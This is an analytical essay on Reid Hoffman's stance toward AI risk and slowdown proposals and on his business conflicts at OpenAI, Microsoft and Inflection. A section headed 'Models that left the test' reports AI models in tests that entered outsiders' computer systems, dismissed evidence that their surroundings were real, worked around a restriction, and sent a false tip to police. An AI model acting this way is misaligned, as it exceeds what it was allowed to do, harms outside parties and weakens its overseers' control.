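Hoffman mostly accepts rules that keep officials informed about what companies are doing, but resists rules that make companies wait. Amodei's proposal has elements of both. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the labs, watching how companies train and run their models. He told CBS that the evaluators could also report how fast they are able to keep up, which might help set a limit on how fast the technology moves. Hoffman has welcomed the evaluators, but he would find it harder to accept them if they regularly told companies to wait.

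### From "not particularly worried" to "genuine"

In November 2023 Hoffman said he was not particularly worried about existential risk. In the January 2025 interview that Fortune carried, he answered the fears of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton by comparing the risk to driving to the airport. The comparison makes the risk sound tiny, since Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about one for every four million 20-mile trips. It also leaves out consent, because a driver accepts the risk for herself and her passengers, while an AI company would be accepting it for everybody.

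Hoffman was more careful with Raskin. He said he would normally put the chance of the danger Raskin described at zero, but he thought it was "above zero", which he found stunning. He then dismissed a 60% chance of extinction, a figure he attributed to Hinton, whose usual public estimate has been 10% to 20%. He didn't say where between "above zero" and 60% he would put the risk.

By September 2026 Hoffman was taking the danger more seriously, at least in public. In *AI for All Americans* (Hoffman, 2026), published four days after Amodei called for a slowdown, he wrote that there is "genuine existential risk" and that it is complicated. He mentioned the researchers who had resigned in protest from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he applauded Amodei's proposal as a serious attempt to reconcile safety with technological leadership.

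Hoffman objects that a deal on how fast AI advances would leave out ordinary Americans. If companies and governments can negotiate when AI is safe enough to advance, he argues, they can also negotiate how it will improve people's lives. He calls for a "dual mandate" of prosperity for the many and American leadership in AI, with safety as a condition of both. For example, he wants local people to decide whether a company may build a data center, and local governments to bargain in public for benefits. He says residents are right to reject a deal that gives a company a thirty-year tax break and leaves them paying for the power lines.

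This is a reasonable addition to Amodei's plan, and it would be needed even if AI carried no existential risk. But it doesn't answer the people who want more time, because a town can negotiate an excellent deal over a data center and be no safer from the model the company trains there. When Hoffman argues against slowing down in the essay, he is arguing against an absolute moratorium, which Amodei doesn't want either.

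Hoffman sounded more like his earlier self on stage in December. He said that slowing down doesn't make people better at predicting the future, Lichtenberg reported. That is probably true, but Amodei wants time to improve safeguards, which would be useful even if people's predictions didn't get better.

Hoffman's forecast that day of a "cyber hurricane" gives the critics' case some support. He said the chance that engineers will need to rewrite the internet to withstand AI is also "above 0%", and that the encryption built into chips will be the slowest part to fix. He pointed to the October attacks that overheated supermarket refrigerators across France. He thought the attacks were Iranian and probably used open models without their safety limits. France has blamed a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it.

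Hoffman's remedy is to put more computing power and effort into defense. That could work if defenders can find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them, but he says some repairs will be slow. Companies could give defenders each new model some months before everyone else. Hoffman could support that as more AI for defense, though it would delay public release.

### Models that left the test

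During 2026, AI models being tested got into computer systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but the tests were mistakenly left connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. Anthropic judged this reckless and misaligned, though it found no attempt to hide anything. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

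Hoffman can fairly say that these incidents support his view of how people learn. By running their models, companies learned something about them that another year of thinking probably would not have revealed. The known damage was small, and the companies disclosed what had happened, which let others check for the same mistake.

They support the critics' case more, though. Iterative deployment is supposed to expose the public to a model only once the company has decided to release it, but here outsiders were exposed during testing, without having agreed to take part. An ordinary setup error was enough to let the models out, and the models' own judgment didn't stop them. This shows that several leading companies had less control over their tests than they thought, but not that a model wants to escape or could take over the internet.

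Visibility was also poor in these incidents. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A spam filter and a false tip are survivable, but two months would be a very long time to leave a problem undetected in the kind of agent swarm that Amodei described.

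Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Hoffman could call that iterative deployment working as it should, while Amodei could call it slowing down until the safeguards catch up. Anthropic could do this alone because it cost fairly little. Holding back a finished model for a year would cost far more, and a company would be under great pressure to release it if its rivals weren't waiting.

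## OpenAI, Inflection and Microsoft: Hoffman's own stake

A slowdown would cost frontier AI companies a lot of money, and Hoffman has invested in two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei, whose proposal he applauded in September 2026, is Anthropic's chief executive. Hoffman has also held positions at competing companies, often at the same time.

| Organization | Hoffman's role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
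| Greylock | General partner, then partner | Since 2009 |
| OpenAI | Funder and adviser | From 2015 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Director | Until March 2023 |
| Microsoft | Director | Since 2017, leaving in 2026 |
| Inflection AI | Co-founder and director | From March 2022 |

Hoffman joined Microsoft's board the year after it bought LinkedIn. According to Reuters' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to step down from Microsoft's board* (2026), he is leaving the board, and Microsoft said this wasn't over any disagreement with its executives about policy or operations.

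Hoffman's board seats at Microsoft and OpenAI overlapped until March 2023, so he helped oversee both an investor and the company it had invested in. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. According to a 2024 decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, that investment gave Microsoft the ability to materially influence OpenAI's policy.

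### Why he left OpenAI's board

Hoffman announced in a post on 3 March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board. Greylock was funding startups, such as the presentation software maker Tome, that paid for OpenAI's tools, and he said he wanted to "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues", Malay Mail (2023) reported. In the post, which NECN quoted, he worried that his seat might appear to lead to "differential economic advancement". He seems to have meant that people might suspect OpenAI of favoring companies he had funded. He said OpenAI had avoided any conflicts so far.

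Inflection was a bigger problem than Tome because it was building the same kind of technology as OpenAI. Hoffman mentioned Inflection in his announcement, as Meyer noted in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (2023), but he presented his departure from OpenAI's board as his own choice. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) reported that Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it. Hoffman had reportedly been telling people that he helped start Inflection mainly for the sake of his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. He declined to comment to Semafor.

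Messages from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI make Semafor's account more believable. In October 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Altman he felt "betrayed" that Hoffman had founded a direct competitor while assuring him that he couldn't possibly find it objectionable. The first item on Altman's list of pros and cons was a pro, that Hoffman had supported OpenAI when no one else would, according to Techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*. OpenAI's leaders were already considering whether to stop their investors from backing rival labs. So Hoffman's public explanation was probably true but incomplete, and it was the only one listeners had when Swisher interviewed him that month.

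### The week OpenAI fired Sam Altman

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors could therefore fire the chief executive without asking Microsoft or any other investor. The board shrank from nine members to six in the months after Hoffman left.

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a director, quit the same day. Altman's allies spent the weekend negotiating for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. By Monday most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, also signed it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced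 that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

Hoffman had no vote in any of this because he had left the board eight months earlier. Semafor's reporter thought Hoffman might have had the stature to stop the dismissal if he had stayed. He still had an interest in the outcome as a director of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and was now offering to hire its staff.

On 5 December, at WIRED's LiveWired event in San Francisco, Hoffman backed Altman and said the world was better off with him in charge. He was still puzzled about the board's reasons, saying "I still don't think we fully know", according to CNBC's *Ex-OpenAI director Reid Hoffman says we still don't 'fully know' why board*. Toner (2023), one of the directors, had partly explained them the week before in a statement announcing her resignation. She wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise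 the company and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI down. Her statement gave no examples, so Hoffman's puzzlement was reasonable.

People outside OpenAI know much more now. In a deposition for Musk's suit in October 2025, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". At the trial in spring 2026, former directors raised concerns about Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that he believes he is completely trustworthy. The former directors have their own reputations to defend, but their testimony matches what Toner wrote within two weeks of the dismissal, before Musk filed his suit.

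Hoffman therefore endorsed Altman without knowing what the board had against him. Altman may still have been the best person for the job, so this doesn't prove that Hoffman was wrong to back him.

The trial documents also show that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two senior colleagues exchanged texts with Altman about who should sit on OpenAI's new board. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, gave one candidate, Diane Greene, a "strong, strong no", GeekWire reported. Two days after the dismissal, Scott had emailed Nadella and others about why the board had acted, according to Internal Tech Emails. It is unclear whether Hoffman, as a Microsoft director, heard Scott's explanation before speaking at the WIRED event.

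ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* reports that an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The verdict therefore did not settle who had behaved well. The claims against Microsoft also failed because they came too late, Fortune (2026) reported.

Musk had also named Hoffman as a defendant, for sitting on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI. US antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director of two large companies that compete. Musk's lawyers argued that the rule is meant to stop rivals from sharing "competitively sensitive information", as quoted in Bangkok Post's *Elon Musk adds Microsoft to suit against OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that the claim was moot because Hoffman had already left. Federal enforcers countered that a resignation isn't enough by itself to end such a claim, according to Law360's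 *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) kept Hoffman as a defendant in only two counts. The jury in 2026 was considering other claims, about OpenAI's charitable purpose and whether its leaders had enriched themselves.

### The Inflection deal

Hoffman founded Inflection with Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, and the researcher Karén Simonyan. The company built its own language models and released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. It raised $1.3 billion that year from investors including Microsoft. Hoffman was also a director of Microsoft, whose Copilot competed with Pi.

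On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Almost all of Inflection's staff went with them. As the CMA describes, Microsoft also made several agreements with the company they were leaving:

- It paid for a license to Inflection's intellectual property. The license was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using its technology and license it to others.
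- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased Inflection's line of credit.
- It let some of the engineers it had hired help Inflection for a transition period.

The regulator removed the sums from its published decision. Press reports put the total at about $650 million, and the Benton Institute's *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe of Microsoft AI Deal* repeats that figure. Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would "have a good outcome today" and that he expected "good future upside". Robison quoted the post in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection is the most* (2024), but noted that Hoffman hadn't made clear whether the investors would get any money.

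Reports soon afterwards said that investors would get back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in, a profit of 10% to 50%. That is poor for a successful startup but very good for one that has just lost nearly all its staff. The $650 million seems too little to cover these returns alone, since the 2023 round was twice that size. Inflection may have added money it hadn't spent, or the multiples may have applied to only some of the funding.

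Hoffman's post explained why investors should be pleased, but not why a company with so much money had given up on its main product. He came closer to explaining that two weeks later in 20VC's *Reid Hoffman* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings. Stebbings worried that large companies with worse products would beat startups because they already had the customers. Hoffman answered that this was "always the challenge in startups" and that distribution matters more than product quality. They were talking about startups in general, but the description fits Pi. The CMA found that Pi was about as capable as many rivals, but that Inflection had struggled to increase or keep its users.

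The company that remained appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to building AI for business customers. It offered its latest model to other companies, including through Microsoft's cloud service. Pi stayed online, but in August 2024 Inflection announced it would limit how much people could use it.

According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, Hoffman did not take part in any portion of the board or committee meetings that reviewed and approved the Inflection deal. He was on Inflection's board at the time, and one of his own investment vehicles and funds tied to Greylock each held less than 10% of the company. Microsoft still counted him as an independent director. His absence from the meetings is good evidence that he didn't vote on a deal that would pay his own funds, but it doesn't rule out informal conversations with Nadella beforehand, though nobody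 has produced evidence of any.

Regulators in both countries questioned whether Microsoft had bought Inflection without calling the deal an acquisition. In September 2024, the CMA decided that the deal counted as a merger it could review, because the team and its know-how were the core of the business. It then cleared the deal, finding that Pi had a very small share of British chatbot visits and that rivals could easily copy its features.

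The US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a review. Microsoft could have faced a fine if it was required to report the deal and didn't, according to Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*. Microsoft said it was confident it had complied. The commission doesn't seem to have announced any decision on Inflection.

The British decision was good for Microsoft but awkward for Hoffman's wider argument. Inflection had a capable model, famous founders and over a billion dollars, and it still couldn't compete for ordinary users. That makes Swisher's worry about power concentrating in a few companies seem more justified.

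### Lina Khan

In July 2024, about a month after news of the Inflection investigation broke, Hoffman publicly accused Lina Khan, the official in charge of it, of waging war on American business. He said he hoped Kamala Harris would replace Khan as head of the commission if elected president. He had given $7 million that year to a leading political committee backing Democrats, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *First Trump, now Harris* (2024), and his remarks angered some of the party's supporters.

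Hoffman was a director of one company in the Inflection investigation and a co-founder of the other, and he was asking a candidate he was helping to elect to remove the investigator, Khan. This is the clearest case of his public advice matching his interests. He may still have sincerely thought Khan was bad for the economy. Many venture capitalists disliked her because she made it harder for large companies to buy startups, which is often how venture capitalists make money.

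Swisher could easily have asked him about it in October, when they discussed Khan. Vox Media's summary doesn't include her question about Khan or his answer, and it is unclear whether she asked about the investigation, OpenAI or Inflection.

Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to succeed Khan, was continuing a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in March 2025, according to *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025).

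Hoffman had given a more general version of his view to 20VC thirteen days after the Inflection deal. He complained that officials think their most important job in AI is to keep big technology companies from dominating, when it should be to get a medical assistant onto every phone. But the two goals are connected, because if two or three companies control the assistant, they will have a lot of say over its price and what it recommends.

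### How much to discount what he says

Experts on corporate governance have mostly worried about whether Hoffman could be loyal to Microsoft. Nell Minow told Meyer that directors like him should pick one company, because AI touches everything Microsoft does and leaving the room for a few votes wouldn't be enough. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, answered that companies often invite such people onto their boards because they know so much about the industry. Podcast listeners similarly have to decide whether Hoffman's knowledge is reason enough to trust him despite his interests.

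Hoffman is a billionaire, so his pay as a Microsoft director matters little to him. He received $360,000 for the 2024 fiscal year, which he took as 949 deferred shares. Semafor's reporter similarly argued that Inflection's failure would have barely affected Hoffman's wealth or reputation. However, this reasoning considers only one company at a time. Hoffman's stakes in rival companies give him less reason to favor any one of them, but a long pause in AI development would hurt them all, so he has a stake in the industry he defends.

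Hoffman's optimism about AI probably came before most of his investments in it. He told 20VC in 2024 that he hadn't changed his mind about AI in twelve years, which would mean he was optimistic before OpenAI existed. If so, he invested because he was optimistic. But changing your mind about something is harder once you have invested in it and publicly recommended it.

Hoffman had used GPT-4 for months before OpenAI released it, so when he described it to Swisher in March 2023, he had far more experience with it than nearly anyone listening.

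It helped less on *Pivot*. When he defended spending on data centers there in January 2025, he said he had no inside information from Microsoft or OpenAI. As a Microsoft director he must have known some of its private plans, so he presumably meant that he wasn't drawing on them. This was proper, because directors aren't free to reveal such plans, but it meant that the audience heard the spending defended by someone who had a stake in it and could offer no inside evidence for it.

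Disclosing a conflict of interest helps less than one might hope. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when their listeners knew about the incentive, and the listeners didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Hoffman may be more careful because, unlike those advisers, he has a public reputation to protect. Still, listeners can't tell from a list of his board seats in the show notes how much to discount what he says.

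How much to adjust for Hoffman's stake depends on what he is claiming. He told 20VC that AI had helped entry-level customer-service workers the most, citing a study at Cresta, which he identified as a Greylock company. He seems to have meant the research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which anyone can read, so his stake in Cresta hardly matters. His stake matters more when he claims "line of sight" to a medical assistant, because listeners mostly have to take his word for it. He deserves more trust when he speaks against his interests, as when he wrote that there is "genuine existential risk" or agreed that companies should have to answer questions about the harm they cause.

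Hoffman's interests will change slightly after he leaves Microsoft's board. He will no longer owe a duty to a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. But he is leaving to spend more time on Manas AI, his drug-discovery company, which also stands to gain from better models arriving sooner.
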